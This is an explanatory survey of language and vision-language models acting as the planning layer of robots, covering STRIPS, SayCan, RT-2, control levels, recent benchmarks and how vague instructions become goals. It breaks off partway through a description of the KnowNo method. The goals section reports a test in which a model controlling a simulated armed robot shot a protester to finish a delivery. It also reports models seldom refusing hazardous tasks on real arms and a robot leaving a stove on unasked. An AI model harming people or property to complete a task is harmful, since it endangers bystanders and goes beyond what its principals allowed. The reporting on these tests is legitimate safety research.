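# Language and vision-language models as the cognition module of embodied agents

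## Why language models came to do the reasoning in robots

An embodied agent is a robot or simulated body that perceives an environment and acts in it. *Foundation Models in Robotics* (2023) uses the term for any AI system that interacts with a virtual or physical world. Since 2022, researchers have increasingly used large language models, the kind of neural network behind chatbots, to do the reasoning for such agents, while other software moves the body. This lets a person state a goal in ordinary words. It is an open question whether the agent still follows that goal after hundreds of decisions. The history of how language models came to be used in robots partly explains why keeping an agent to its goal is difficult.

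### The parts of an embodied agent

Suppose someone tells a household robot to clear a table that holds a half-full glass, two plates and a newspaper. The cognition module is the part of the robot that interprets the request (including whether the newspaper should go too), identifies what is on the table and chooses a first step. It outputs a subgoal, a short instruction such as "pick up the glass". A controller carries out the subgoal by moving the wheels, arm and gripper. The controller may be hand-written code or a trained policy, which is a neural network that maps sensor readings to movements.

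A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained to predict text. Given the instruction "clear the table", it can propose an order of work, but a person or another program must first describe the table in words. A vision-language model (VLM) also takes images or video, so it can work from a photograph of the table, but its output is still text. A vision-language-action model (VLA) turns camera images and an instruction directly into robot movements. In a hierarchical agent, an LLM or VLM sets the subgoals and a separate controller, often a VLA, carries them out. A flat VLA receives the original instruction directly, with no planner above it.

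A robot needs a great deal of knowledge to carry out even a small household request. *Using Natural Language for Human-Robot Collaboration in the Real World* (2025) points out that most action verbs cover many variations of a task, depending on the object, and that verbs like "cook" cover an especially wide range. Boiling an egg, for example, takes very different movements from roasting a chicken. For most of the history of robotics, people had to write such knowledge down.

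### Planning with hand-written actions

The classic example is Shakey, a wheeled cart that pushed large boxes between rooms at the research institute SRI in the late 1960s and early 1970s. Nilsson and Fikes (1970), in *STRIPS*, set out the planning program for this work. STRIPS holds a description of the world as a set of logical statements. For each action, a programmer writes down the preconditions that must hold before the robot can take it, the statements that become true afterwards (the add list) and the statements that stop being true (the delete list). An entry for the table might look like this:

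```
pick-up(glass, table)
  preconditions:  robot at table, glass on table, gripper empty
  add:            robot holding glass
  delete:         glass on table, gripper empty
```

The goal is also a logical statement. Nilsson and Fikes wrote "push a box to place b" as the statement that some object is a box and is at b.

Planning starts from the difference between the current state and the goal. If the goal is "glass in sink" and the glass is on the table, a theorem prover tries and fails to derive the goal from the description of the current state. The program then searches for an action whose add list (the facts the action makes true) would complete the proof. It finds one that puts the glass in the sink and makes that action's preconditions (robot holding the glass, robot at the sink) its new subgoals. Repeating this gives a full plan: go to the table, pick up the glass, go to the sink,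 and put the glass in.

An earlier planner at SRI, by Cordell Green, needed an explicit rule for everything an action leaves unchanged, for example that objects stay where they are when the robot drives off. This difficulty is called the frame problem. Nilsson and Fikes avoided it by assuming that anything missing from an action's two lists stays as it was. In 1998 Drew McDermott and colleagues gave the field a standard notation, the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which keeps preconditions and effects and separates the description of a domain from the starting state and goals of a particular problem.

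Before the robot moves, a program can check that every step in a plan of this sort will have its preconditions met and that the plan will reach the goal, provided the description of the world is right. *STRIPS, a retrospective* (Fikes and Nilsson, 1993) describes how the SRI group extended this checking to the run itself. For each point in a plan, their software computed a "kernel", the set of statements that must be true there for the remaining steps to work. After every action it tested the goal, then the kernels from last to first, and resumed from the latest point whose kernel held. If someone had already carried the glass to the sink, the robot would skip that part of the plan, and if it had dropped the glass within reach, it would try again. The program stored the goal as a fixed statement, so the goal would not have changed even over a thousand steps. The monitor did assume that the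 sensor readings were correct, so a misread camera image could still make it resume from the wrong point.

Homes fit poorly with the assumptions behind this kind of planning. Fikes and Nilsson assumed that only one action could happen at a time, that actions were effectively instantaneous, and that nothing changed except through the plan. A child who walks off with a plate while the robot is working violates the first and third assumptions. It is also impossible to list all of an action's preconditions. The computer scientist John McCarthy gave the example of crossing a river in a rowboat. The oars and rowlocks must be present, unbroken and of matching size, and anyone can always add another requirement. Picking up a glass raises the same problem, because the glass may be stuck to the table, too hot to touch or still in use. Someone also has to express "clear the table" as a logical formula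 before planning can start.

Cognitive architectures were designed to give an agent memory and learning as well as planning. A leading one, Soar, dates from the early 1980s, and *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (2022) lists real-world robots, computer games and large simulations among its uses. As *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023) describes it, Soar keeps the agent's current perceptions, goals and intermediate results in working memory, and keeps if-then rules, facts about the world and records of past behaviour in long-term memory. In each cycle, Soar uses the rules whose conditions match working memory to propose and rank possible actions, selects the best one, and uses further rules to carry it out. If no action is available, or several tie, Soar creates a subgoal to resolve the impasse, and in this way breaks large tasks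 into smaller ones.

Soar agents can learn, so their programmers did not have to foresee everything. The robot in *A Computational Model for Situated Task Learning with Interactive Instruction* (2016) learned tasks from a person's instructions, but it worked on a table top with small blocks and four locations that stood for a pantry, a garbage bin, a table and a stove. Sumers and colleagues say that cognitive architectures lost popularity in AI because they work only in domains that logical predicates can describe and because they need many rules in advance. Some researchers still favour patient teaching. *Using Natural Language for Human-Robot Collaboration in the Real World* describes a hypothetical robot that arrives with general household skills and learns a family's routines from them over time. Teaching seems sensible for details particular to one family, such as where it keeps its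 mugs, but slow for everything that families have in common.

### What a language model supplies and what it lacks

A language model already has much of the common knowledge a robot needs. Sumers and colleagues compare it to a rule system whose rules nobody wrote. Given a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible continuation, based on its training on internet text. Text about spilled drinks often mentions sponges and cloths, so the model gives "find a sponge" a high probability after "I spilled my drink", without anyone having to define a predicate for spills.

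With a language model, the robot at the table can take a request phrased in any way, including indirect ones such as "we've finished eating". The model can break the request into steps in a sensible order, and the same model works in a kitchen, a garage or an office without a hand-built description of each. The drawback is that a theorem prover can't check the plan, because the plan is text with no list of preconditions. The model's behaviour is also hard to analyse or control, as Sumers and colleagues note, because nobody can read its billions of parameters as rules and its output is partly random.

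Text alone also gives the model no information about the particular robot and room. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) notes that a model asked how a robot would bring someone an apple may answer that the robot could go to a nearby store and buy one. Asked for help with a spill, it may suggest a vacuum cleaner, which is useless if the house has none or the robot cannot operate it. Such answers are reasonable as text, but they are bad commands for a machine with one arm and a short list of skills. Tying words to the objects, places and feasible actions at hand is called grounding, and *Towards General Embodied Intelligence* (Yuan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) still lists it among the main obstacles to putting language models in robots.

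### SayCan: multiplying what helps by what will work

Ahn and colleagues, at Google's robotics group and its sister company Everyday Robots, offered an early and influential answer called SayCan. Their wheeled robot had one arm with a two-fingered gripper and worked in an office kitchen. It had a library of short skills, each labeled in plain words such as "pick up the sponge". The language model was PaLM, with 540 billion parameters.

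SayCan does not let the language model write freely. The software gives it the instruction and the steps taken so far, and reads off the probability of each skill's label as the next line. This is the estimate that the skill would help. A second estimate comes from a value function, a network trained by reinforcement learning to predict from the current camera image whether the skill would succeed if the robot tried it now. The robot then takes the skill with the highest product:

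score(skill) = P(skill helps, given the instruction) × P(skill succeeds, given the current state)

The multiplication is based on the assumption that a skill makes no progress if it fails, and that if it succeeds, it makes progress with the probability that it was the right skill to choose.

For example, a robot at the sink might be told to "clear the table", which is across the room and has a single cup on it. The calculation below uses made-up figures for three skills.

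| Skill | Probability that it helps (language model) | Probability that it succeeds now (value function) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the cup | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Go to the table | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| Find a sponge | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.07 |

If the robot followed the language score alone, it would try to pick up the cup before reaching the table, and its gripper would close on air. Multiplying the two scores makes it go to the table first. The software then appends "go to the table" to the text and repeats the calculation. With the cup in view, the chance of a successful grasp might rise to 0.85 and the language score for picking up the cup to 0.75, for a product of about 0.64, and the robot picks it up. The loop continues until the highest-scoring option is "done".

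The method can fail when the value function is wrong. If the success estimate for the cup is 0.10 even though the robot is standing right beside it, the product falls to 0.075. A sponge with a language score of 0.15 and a success estimate of 0.70 then scores higher, at 0.105, so the robot goes to find a sponge and leaves the cup on the table.

Ahn and colleagues tested SayCan on 101 instructions and counted a result as a success if at least two of three judges approved it. In a mock kitchen, where the robot had learned its skills, SayCan chose a correct sequence of skills for 84% of the instructions and completed 74% of them. In the real kitchen, it planned almost as well, at 81%, but completed only 60% because the physical skills worked much less reliably there.

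Both factors in the product improved the results. When the researchers removed the value functions and took the language model's highest-scoring skill each time, correct plans fell from 84% to 67%. The drop was steepest, from 64% to 18%, on 11 instructions that depended on the state of the robot and its surroundings, such as "put the coke on the counter" given at different stages of completion. Results were far worse without the language model. A skill policy that received the full instruction directly completed none of the 101 instructions. A version that matched each instruction to the most similar known command completed 9%, all of them requests for a single skill. Replacing PaLM with FLAN, an older and smaller language model, cut completed tasks from 74% to 61%, which suggested that robots would improve as language models did.

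SayCan did not always keep to its goal. The language model accounted for 65% of its errors. SayCan had trouble with negation, as in "bring me a snack that isn't an apple", though prompting the model to write a short explanation first helped. It completed 47% of the 15 longest instructions, and most of the failures came from stopping early, such as after bringing one of two objects. Its goal was a line of text at the top of a prompt, and the task ended when "done" became the most likely continuation. STRIPS would have tested its goal formula and found the second object missing.

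### From SayCan to models that output movements

Another flaw in SayCan was that the software added each chosen skill to the prompt whether or not the robot had completed it. *Inner Monologue* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2022) addressed this by adding a line to the prompt after each step, stating whether the skill had succeeded and, in the fuller version, which objects were in view. In a variant, the model could output questions for a person to answer. Huang and colleagues ran 120 trials in the same kind of kitchen, and in some of them people deliberately made the robot's skills fail. SayCan completed 30.8%, a version with success reports 48.7%, and one with success reports and object lists 60.4%. On combined driving and handling tasks with interference, the rate rose from zero to 75%.

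Much of that gain came from retrying after failures. In the kitchen, people supplied the object lists, so not all of the feedback was automatic. The planner also sometimes proposed skills for objects that were not there, despite the feedback. In one demonstration, a person changed the goal halfway through and later said "finish the previous task", and the planner switched correctly both times. Huang and colleagues caution that such behaviour varied in consistency.

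A text description of a scene can leave out details that a planner needs. "A red block and a blue block", for example, leaves out which one is on top. *PaLM-E* (Driess, Xia and colleagues, 2023) gave the planner images directly. An encoder converts each image into a series of vectors of the same size as those the language model uses for words, and these are inserted among the word vectors in the prompt. The model still outputs text, which goes to a separate controller. In one set-up, the model issued subgoals about once a second and the controller issued movements five times a second. Unlike SayCan, PaLM-E had no separate filter to screen the model's choices, so the model had to learn from its training data and prompt which skills were available.

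On two simulated planning tasks that involved grasping and stacking objects, the best version of PaLM-E succeeded in 82.5% and 76.2% of cases. SayCan succeeded in 38.7% and 33.3%, even with perfect information about which skills were possible. Driess and colleagues attributed this to the limits of SayCan's success estimate, which covers what the robot can do now but gives little information about what a move will make possible later. Besides being able to see the scene, PaLM-E had the advantage of training on 320 examples of each task. It also benefited from broader training. With an ordinary image encoder, it succeeded in 30.6% and 32.9% of cases when trained only on data from this robot, and in 74.1% and 74.6% when web images, text and data from other robots were added.

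In all these systems, only the planner used knowledge from the web, and the controller learned from robot data alone. In *RT-2*, Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023) extended that knowledge to the controller and introduced the term "vision-language-action model". They wrote each robot movement as a string of eight whole numbers: three for the change in the hand's position, three for its rotation, one for the gripper and one to signal whether the task is finished. They then trained existing VLMs to produce these strings as text. The training mixed web data with demonstrations that 13 robots had collected over 17 months in an office kitchen.

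The resulting model could place an object on a particular number or icon, although the demonstrations contained no such instructions. When it wrote out a reasoning step first, it could select a rock as an improvised hammer. It gained no new movements, only new uses for those in the robot data. The largest version, with 55 billion parameters, was too big for the robot's own computer, so it ran in the cloud and sent one to three commands a second to the robot. The model indicated the end of a task with one number in its output, whereas STRIPS had established it by proof.

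Later work has superseded all four systems. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, write that approaches like SayCan were hard to extend to new robots and places because they relied on a fixed library of actions and a specific environment. Liang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Large Model Empowered Embodied AI*, make a similar criticism of RT-2's coarse numerical steps and closed code, and describe the open models and continuous movements that followed. General-purpose models have changed the most. In 2023 PaLI, a leading VLM without robot training, could not solve the planning tasks that Driess and colleagues gave it. Qin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Agentic Robots*, report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with no task-specific training, directed a robot arm through 42 simulated tasks with an average success rate of 22.48%, compared with 19.34% for the best specially trained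 policy they tested. Those rates are still low, and general-purpose models are slow and expensive to run. VLAs are faster, but Qin and colleagues find that VLAs working alone on long tasks do not reliably track progress, adapt the plan or recover from failures. This is the main argument for keeping a reasoning model above the controller.

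## Choosing how the model controls the body

If a reasoning model sits above the controller, a designer still has to decide how to divide the work between them. The options range from having the model set the force in every joint to having it send a trained controller a command such as "walk forward" and wait while the controller carries it out. This choice can affect how capable the same model appears, and it determines how many decisions the model makes before a task ends.

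### The levels of control

The table below starts with the lowest level.

| What the model outputs | What it must know | How often it must answer | How it typically fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor commands: a force or angle for each joint | The body's weight, joints and balance | Tens of times a second for a legged robot | The robot falls |
| Hand targets: a position, an angle and a gripper opening | Where objects are in three dimensions, sometimes to the millimetre | After each movement | The gripper closes beside the object, or the arm knocks something over |
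| Controller code | The geometry or physics of the task and the functions on offer | Before the run and after each failed attempt | The program crashes or relies on a wrong estimate of the scene |
| A reward and a training plan for reinforcement learning | Which behaviour to reward and how to train it | Before the run, with hours of training to follow | The controller never learns the behaviour |
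| The name of a fixed skill | Which skills exist and when each one works | Once per skill | No skill fits, or the chosen one cannot work yet |
| Instructions or corrections for a pretrained controller | What the controller does well and where the robot is | Every few seconds, or when something goes wrong | The model overrides good movements, accepts bad ones or loses its place |

Suppose a robot has to pick up a glass from a table. If the model sets target positions for the hand, it must work out from camera images that the glass stands, say, 42 centimetres ahead and 10 to the left. Inverse kinematics, a geometric calculation, then converts the target into joint angles. If the model uses fixed skills, as in SayCan, it only has to choose "pick up the glass" from a list, but the robot cannot fold a newspaper unless somebody has built a skill for that. Many systems mix levels of control, for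 example by letting a model that sets hand targets also run code.

### The same models at different levels

Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026), in *Claude plays robotics*, tested twelve general-purpose models for Anthropic at all of these levels except fixed skills. The simulated bodies were a pendulum, a hopping robot, a pair of pinball flippers, a four-legged Unitree Go2 with 12 powered joints, a Unitree G1 humanoid with 29, and a Franka Panda arm with seven. The researchers invented the pinball task, in which the model tries to keep a ball in the air, because pendulums and hoppers appear often in training data. They also ran some models on a real Go2.

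Models answer too slowly to balance anything, so in the toy and legged tasks the simulator paused while the model chose its next action. Those results are an upper limit because they show what a model could do if it answered instantly. The simulator kept running for the arm, which does not need to balance while it waits for the model.

The Embody benchmark averages normalised scores over every body and task except a separate navigation suite. Claude Opus 4 scored 0.115 and Claude Mythos Preview, generally the strongest model in the tests, scored 0.389. The average is useful for ranking models, but because the tasks differ so much, a designer can learn little from it about what a model can do with a particular body.

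On the toy tasks, newer models did better mostly because they improved more on retries, after seeing what had gone wrong. Average first attempts at the pendulum and the flippers were about equally good across most models. Gains from retries are less reassuring for a real humanoid, which does not reset itself after a fall.

Legged robots were much harder to control. When it commanded the joints directly, Claude Opus 4.6 could keep the quadruped balanced but could not get it to stand up. Python controllers worked better, and those from Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview balanced the quadruped for nearly two seconds. No model got the humanoid up from the floor. The models could also train a controller by reinforcement learning, which meant writing the reward, choosing the network and managing up to four hours of training. On the toy tasks, nearly all of them did worse this way than by writing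 the controller in code.

For the arm, Berman and colleagues used 40 kitchen tasks from the LIBERO benchmark, such as putting a plate on the stove. At each step the model sent seven numbers to move the hand and gripper, and received camera images and force readings but no object coordinates. Each model completed between 0 and 5.5% of the tasks. Newer models usually got further before failing.

One small tool, a cursor, raised Mythos Preview's success rate on ten of the tasks from 6% to 32%. The model could move the cursor over the gripper camera's image to read off the object and the distance at that point. Depth maps and labelled outlines of objects, which contain similar information spread over a whole image, made almost no difference. Much of the difficulty was therefore in working out exactly where things were.

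The researchers also deleted most of the earlier record from the model's context, keeping only the first ten turns and the latest six or twelve. Only Opus 4.6 did significantly worse, so most models were relying on the last few steps. The first turn mattered more, because without it models stopped following basic conventions and got stuck in loops.

### Why slow answers lead to subgoals

To balance a legged robot in real time, a controller has to send about 83 commands a second, or one every 12 milliseconds. Berman and colleagues put the speed of models that skip written reasoning at 0.2 to 0.4 answers a second, or one every 2.5 to 5 seconds. While it waits for a single answer, the robot needs this many commands:

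- with the fastest answers, 83 × 2.5 ≈ 208
- with the slowest, 83 × 5 = 415

With a high reasoning setting, a typical answer took 15 to 60 seconds, which corresponds to roughly 1,200 to 5,000 commands.

A rough calculation shows what would happen to the robot in the meantime. Treat a standing humanoid as a weight balanced at height h above its feet. If nothing corrects it, a small initial lean θ₀ grows over time t as

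θ(t) ≈ θ₀ × cosh(t / τ), where τ = √(h / g)

and g is the acceleration of gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. For a height of 0.7 metres, τ is about 0.27 seconds, and a lean of a tenth of a degree grows to 45 degrees in about 1.8 seconds. The robot is on its way to the floor before even the fastest answer arrives. The model could pack 208 commands into one answer, but it would then have to predict two and a half seconds of balance and foot contact without any new sensor readings.

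The alternative is to have the model output something that stays valid until its next answer. A joint force is valid for a few milliseconds, but "walk forward at half a metre a second" may be valid for several seconds, and "go to the table" for half a minute. The last is a subgoal, and something faster than the model has to turn it into joint commands. This can be a program. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, had GPT-6 Astra write a controller for two simulated hands at a piano. The program sent a set of 45 joint values every 0.05 seconds, far faster than the model could have answered.

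Newer models have not closed the gap. *AgentRoboCritic* (Du, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) timed GPT-6 Astra on 74 tasks and found a median of 31.9 seconds from observation to action, compared with 0.11 seconds for π0.5, a widely used VLA. If an arm can hold still, the delay mostly just wastes time, but waiting can also do harm. In *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* (Leet, Menon and colleagues, 2026), which tested models on a real pair of arms, long pauses by Google's Gemini 4 Argon sometimes left an arm straining against gravity until it overheated and the trial ended.

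### Steering a trained controller

In Anthropic's navigation tests, a trained gait controller moved the quadruped's legs, leaving the model to set forward, sideways and turning speeds using images from a forward camera. The eleven tasks included walking to a marked table, getting through a maze, returning to the start from memory and noticing that something was corrupting the robot's commands. Mythos Preview scored 54 out of 100 and Opus 4.6 about 40.

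The robot no longer fell over, but the models kept losing track of its position. Adding its compass heading as a line of text helped every model. Planning a whole route from a map was harder. Models could learn an easy L-shaped course after a few practice runs, but neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 completed a longer one, even after twenty. On the real Go2, no model completed a lap of the office corridors. In another run, Opus 4.6 treated a small bin as out of the way because it appeared left of a crosshair on the image, and the robot walked into the bin and dragged it a couple of metres.

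For the arm, Berman and colleagues paired each model with a VLA called MolmoAct. The VLA proposed each movement, and the model could accept, edit or replace it. Every model did much better than it had with direct control, yet none did as well as MolmoAct alone. Mythos Preview did worse than Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 because it overrode the VLA too often.

The researchers then created three tasks that MolmoAct could not do. Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 accepted its proposals about as often as before, which suggests that their earlier deference did not reflect good judgment. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 deferred less and completed some trials, but only Mythos Preview solved a significant share. The results are rough, with 36 trials per model, but they suggest that a tendency to intervene can hurt performance when the controller can do the task and help when it cannot. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities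 of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026) describes a later hybrid in which π0.5 handled 85.6% of the executed steps and GPT-6 Astra generated or corrected the rest.

### Programs the model writes for itself

Code is attractive because it runs at full speed and people can read it. It is less clear how much of such systems' success comes from the model and how much from the functions people have written for it. A function that stacks objects in order, for example, already solves most of a stacking task. *CaP-X* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a study from Nvidia, Berkeley, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, set out to separate the two contributions. It tested twelve models on seven simulated tasks, such as lifting a cube, wiping up a spill and passing an object between two arms, with 100 trials per condition.

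In the easiest condition, the model had ready-made functions and the exact positions of objects from the simulator. The next condition replaced the exact positions with estimates from camera data. The third replaced the ready-made functions with their basic parts, such as a function that finds "red cube" in an image and another that solves for joint angles. The last also removed the usage examples. Average success fell at each stage. Crashes accounted for only part of the decline, so some programs ran but did the wrong thing. In the last condition, no model matched the 88.5% success rate of the reference programs that seven of the researchers had written and debugged with the same functions.

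Extra computation during the run recovered much of the lost performance. Most models improved when they could read error messages and printed output and then write more code. Adding raw camera images made results worse. The best results came from having a separate VLM describe in words what had changed since the last attempt. With these descriptions, Gemini 3 Pro did better with basic functions than it had in a single attempt with ready-made ones.

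Fu and colleagues built these findings into a system called CaP-Agent0. At each turn it generates nine candidate programs and merges them into one. It also has nine helper functions that a model extracted from earlier successful programs. CaP-Agent0 matched or beat the human programs on four of the seven tasks. The comparison somewhat favours CaP-Agent0, because it could look at the result and write new code during a trial, whereas the human programs were fixed. Its helper functions also came from successful runs on the same seven tasks.

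CaP-Agent0 followed changed instructions more often than π0.5, a VLA, though it still failed most of the time. The researchers tested both on 30 tasks from LIBERO-PRO, a modified version of LIBERO. When they changed the instruction to name a different object in the same scene, π0.5 completed at most 1% of trials in each of three task groups, while CaP-Agent0 completed 14 to 18%. When they swapped the objects' positions instead, the results were closer, at 17 to 38% for π0.5 and 12 to 26% for CaP-Agent0. The VLA seems to have repeated what it had learned to do in that scene, regardless of the instruction.

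Training can also improve a small model's code. Fu and colleagues used reinforcement learning on a model with 7 billion parameters, rewarding programs that worked in simulation. On a real arm, its success rate rose from 24% to 84% for lifting a cube and from 12% to 76% for stacking, over 25 trials each. The improvement carried over from simulation to the real arm because the program called the same functions in both.

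### What newer models have changed

Direct control of arms has improved greatly since Anthropic's tests. GPT-6 Astra outscored the best trained policy on the simulated two-arm tasks of the RoboDojo benchmark by giving hand targets, with no trained controller underneath. The interface alone cannot explain this result, because Zhang and colleagues gave the same interface to GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-Flash, which completed 0.88% and 1.92% of trials. Astra's performance also varied widely between tasks. It sorted objects according to a verbal instruction in 30% of trials, while no trained policy exceeded 0.7%, but it built a tower in 2%, compared with 78.7% for the best trained policy.

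Better software around the model raised the results further. *JustRUA* (Wang, Dang and colleagues, 2026) kept GPT-6 Astra and changed only the harness, the software that connects the model to the robot. The score on RoboDojo, which gives credit for partly finished tasks, rose from 29.7 to 50.3. Keeping every earlier image in the context and stopping each movement after about 0.8 seconds so that the model could look again first raised the score to 38.0. Adding depth images, which another program estimated from the ordinary camera images, then cut the number of times the gripper closed on nothing from 41 to 16 in 42 trials. The last change removed a limit on the model's number of decisions and let it run code, which it used almost entirely to calculate positions from pixels. This version cost at least $12.53 per trial.

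GPT-6 Astra benefited from both more images and depth, whereas depth maps barely helped the models in Anthropic's tests and raw images hurt the code-writing models in CaP-X. Named skills such as "pick" and "handover" did not help GPT-6 Astra; it scored 34.6 with them and 38.0 with plain hand targets. A skill is worth adding when it supplies an ability the model lacks, as in CaP-X, where the skills included perception and geometry that the models struggled to write themselves. The skills in JustRUA only renamed combinations of movements that the model could already command.

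The remaining failures are mostly physical. Du and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra state its intention with each action, and a second copy of the model judged whether the action had achieved it. In a sample of 400 actions, the judge agreed with human labels of success or failure 79% of the time. Across 12 benchmarks, the most common problem was a bad grasp, usually because the gripper was slightly off. The model eventually recovered from 57.7% of its failures, but from only about a third of those that involved aligning two parts.

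Only 0.2% of failed actions involved the wrong object, order or category. This figure leaves out mistaken intentions, because the judge compared each action with the model's own stated intention. If the model stated that it would press the wrong button and then pressed it, the action counted as a success. *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides separate evidence that current models understand instructions. Three of the four models tested followed instructions almost perfectly, and all four scored lowest on general manipulation.

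Results on real robots have been worse. Zhang and colleagues stopped their hardware trials after Astra repeatedly gave unsafe commands and damaged equipment. In *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (Zhou, Hou and colleagues, 2026), the same model succeeded in 76% of trials on one simulated benchmark but only 40% on real robots, though the tasks differed. Leet and colleagues tried nine models on six real tasks with a limit of 40 actions. The best averaged 45 to 48% of the available credit and seldom finished a task. Scores doubled about every 54 days between July and October 2026, but that trend cannot continue for long on this test because a score of 48% can double only once more.

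### Matching the level to the body and the task

The choice depends first on what the body does when commands stop. A humanoid falls, so it needs a fast controller underneath the model. Most commercial quadrupeds already have a trained gait controller, and there is little reason to replace it with a model. For an unusual body with no such controller, having the model write code is a sensible step before reinforcement learning, because most models were better at it and a failed program wastes minutes rather than hours.

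An arm on a fixed base can wait for the model, so the model can control it at any level. If a VLA already does the task well, the model should probably set only the subgoals and leave the movements to the VLA, because supervision made a competent VLA worse in Anthropic's tests. If the objects or the instruction differ from what the VLA learned, having the model set hand targets or write code is more promising, as long as the user can accept a slow and expensive robot. In trials by Leet and colleagues, the fastest setting of GPT-6 Astra took 1.1 minutes and cost $4.51 for each completed part of a task. Direct control is still poorly suited to tight insertions and moving objects.

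Ordinary software should enforce the physical limits, whatever the level at which the model controls the body. Leet and colleagues put two checks between the model and the arms. One kept every command within the hardware's range, and the other limited how far an arm could move in one action. Such checks work even when the model has misjudged the scene, though they cannot detect a safe movement towards the wrong goal.

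Longer tasks favour subgoals, provided that the controller reliably carries them out, because the model makes fewer decisions. If the model observes the scene and decides what to do every 0.8 seconds, as in JustRUA, it makes 750 decisions in ten minutes of movement. If it sets one subgoal every 20 seconds, it makes 30. Each decision is another chance to misread the goal and adds to the record that the model has to carry forward.

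## Turning an instruction into a goal with limits

Before an agent can keep to a goal, its cognition module has to work out what the goal is. In STRIPS, a programmer wrote the goal as a formula, but someone at home says only "tidy the desk" and doesn't stay to answer questions.

Suppose the desk holds an open laptop, a half-full mug, some handwritten notes, three pens, a receipt and a bottle of pills. The instruction does not settle which objects it covers, what a tidy desk looks like, what the robot must leave alone or when it should stop. A complete version might look like this:

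```
tidy the desk
  objects:         everything on the desk top; not the drawers, chair or floor
  finished state:  mug in the kitchen, pens in the holder, papers in one stack
  do not touch:    laptop, pills
  limits:          carry no liquid over the laptop; throw nothing away
  stop when:       the finished state holds, or only doubtful items remain
```

People don't spell out their goals and limits in full, so the model has to infer most of them. A mistake at this stage is hard to catch later. If the robot mistakes someone's notes for waste paper, it can plan and grip well and report success even though it has thrown the notes away.

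### Four kinds of gap

| Problem with the instruction | Example | What usually resolves it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity: the words fit more than one thing | "Put the book back", with two books on the desk | A clue in the room, or a question |
| Missing preference: several results would count as done, and the person cares which | The notes could go in a stack, a folder or a drawer | Knowledge of the person's habits, or a question |
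| Impossible request | "Put the monitor in the drawer", when it does not fit | Saying so and offering an alternative |
| Unstated safety limit | The shortest path for the mug crosses the laptop | Common sense, without a question |

A person who gives an ambiguous instruction already knows what they mean, but they may not have thought about a missing preference until the robot asks. Their answer is worth storing, because they will probably want the notes in the same place next week.

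Whether a request is feasible can depend on how it is interpreted. In *OGAM* (2026), a language model classified 87 generated instructions as feasible (24), infeasible (62) or hazardous (1). Human reviewers agreed with 74 of the classifications. Most of the disagreements were about instructions to put one object "in" another that was not a container, where "in" could mean "on top of".

When nothing above the controller judges feasibility, a robot can do the wrong task or create a hazard. In the same tests, OpenVLA, an older open VLA, received all 87 instructions directly. It completed none of the feasible ones, and in 43 episodes it carried out or visibly attempted a task from its training instead. Thirteen episodes produced hazards that nobody had requested. For example, when told to "put the rack in the stove", the robot turned the stove on and left it on.

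People leave safety limits unsaid because another adult would supply them. *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) opens in an imagined care home, where a resident says "Run me a bath—nice and toasty" without adding that the water must not scald.

Kezin, hronir and Chua (2026), in *We Gave Five AIs a Robot, a Package and a Gun*, tested a much more extreme unstated limit. They gave models control of a simulated armed robot whose only task was to deliver a package. When a protester blocked the warehouse entrance, GPT-5.6 shot the protester in 21 of 30 runs and continued the delivery. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra never shot anyone. The result suggests that whether an agent respects a limit its instruction leaves out can depend on the model.

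### Infer, ask, refuse or stop

The model should fill most gaps in an instruction by inferring the answer. It can assume that pens belong in the pen holder, and if that is wrong, the owner can move them back in a few seconds. Asking makes more sense when the possible answers lead to different results and a wrong guess is hard to undo, as with the notes.

A robot should refuse a request if it is harmful in itself, or if it is reasonable but made to the wrong helper. In *ARC*, a company's proposal for governing robots, Eide and Holt (2026) give the example of a care-home resident who says "Give me my insulin". They argue that the robot should decline politely, call a nurse and record the exchange, because giving medicine is outside its authority even if it is physically able to do so.

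Current models rarely refuse once they control a robot. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) describes RoboHarm, a test that gave two general-purpose models and a VLA five hazardous tasks on real robot arms. The models explicitly refused 22 times in 300 trials, and 20 of those refusals came from one model on one task. A VLA cannot refuse in words, so *Look Before You Jump In* (2026), a test of household hazards, counts it as declining if its gripper stays within 3 centimetres of its starting point and touches nothing. This rule may overcount refusals, because a VLA that does not understand the instruction may also stay still.

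A robot should stop when a task becomes unsafe halfway through, for example when a cat jumps into the basket where the robot is about to put a dumbbell. But cutting the motors can be dangerous if the robot is holding a hot drink or standing on one leg. Eide and Holt propose a fixed sequence: secure whatever the robot is holding, announce the problem, withdraw to a safe position, notify the person responsible and wait.

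### Deciding when to ask

A robot that asks about everything is useless, and one that never asks will sooner or later throw away the notes. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), at Princeton and Google DeepMind, offered an influential way to set the balance in *Robots That Ask For Help*. One of their examples is a robot that has to put "the bowl" in a microwave when there is a metal bowl and a plastic one. Their system, KnowNo, uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns a model's unreliable confidence scores into a set of answers with a known error rate. It works as follows:

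1. The designers collect N example situations like those the robot will meet, and a person marks the correct next step in each.
2. For each situation, the language model writes several candidate steps. The software gives each one a letter and adds a further option, "none of these".
3. The model sees the list as a multiple-choice question, and the software reads off the probability of each letter. Comparing single letters avoids a bias towards steps that take fewer words to write.
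4. For each example, the software computes a score s = 1 − p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the correct option. A high score means that the model did not expect the right answer.
5. The designers choose an acceptable error rate ε. The software sorts the N scores from lowest to highest and takes the one at position ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. Call this score q.
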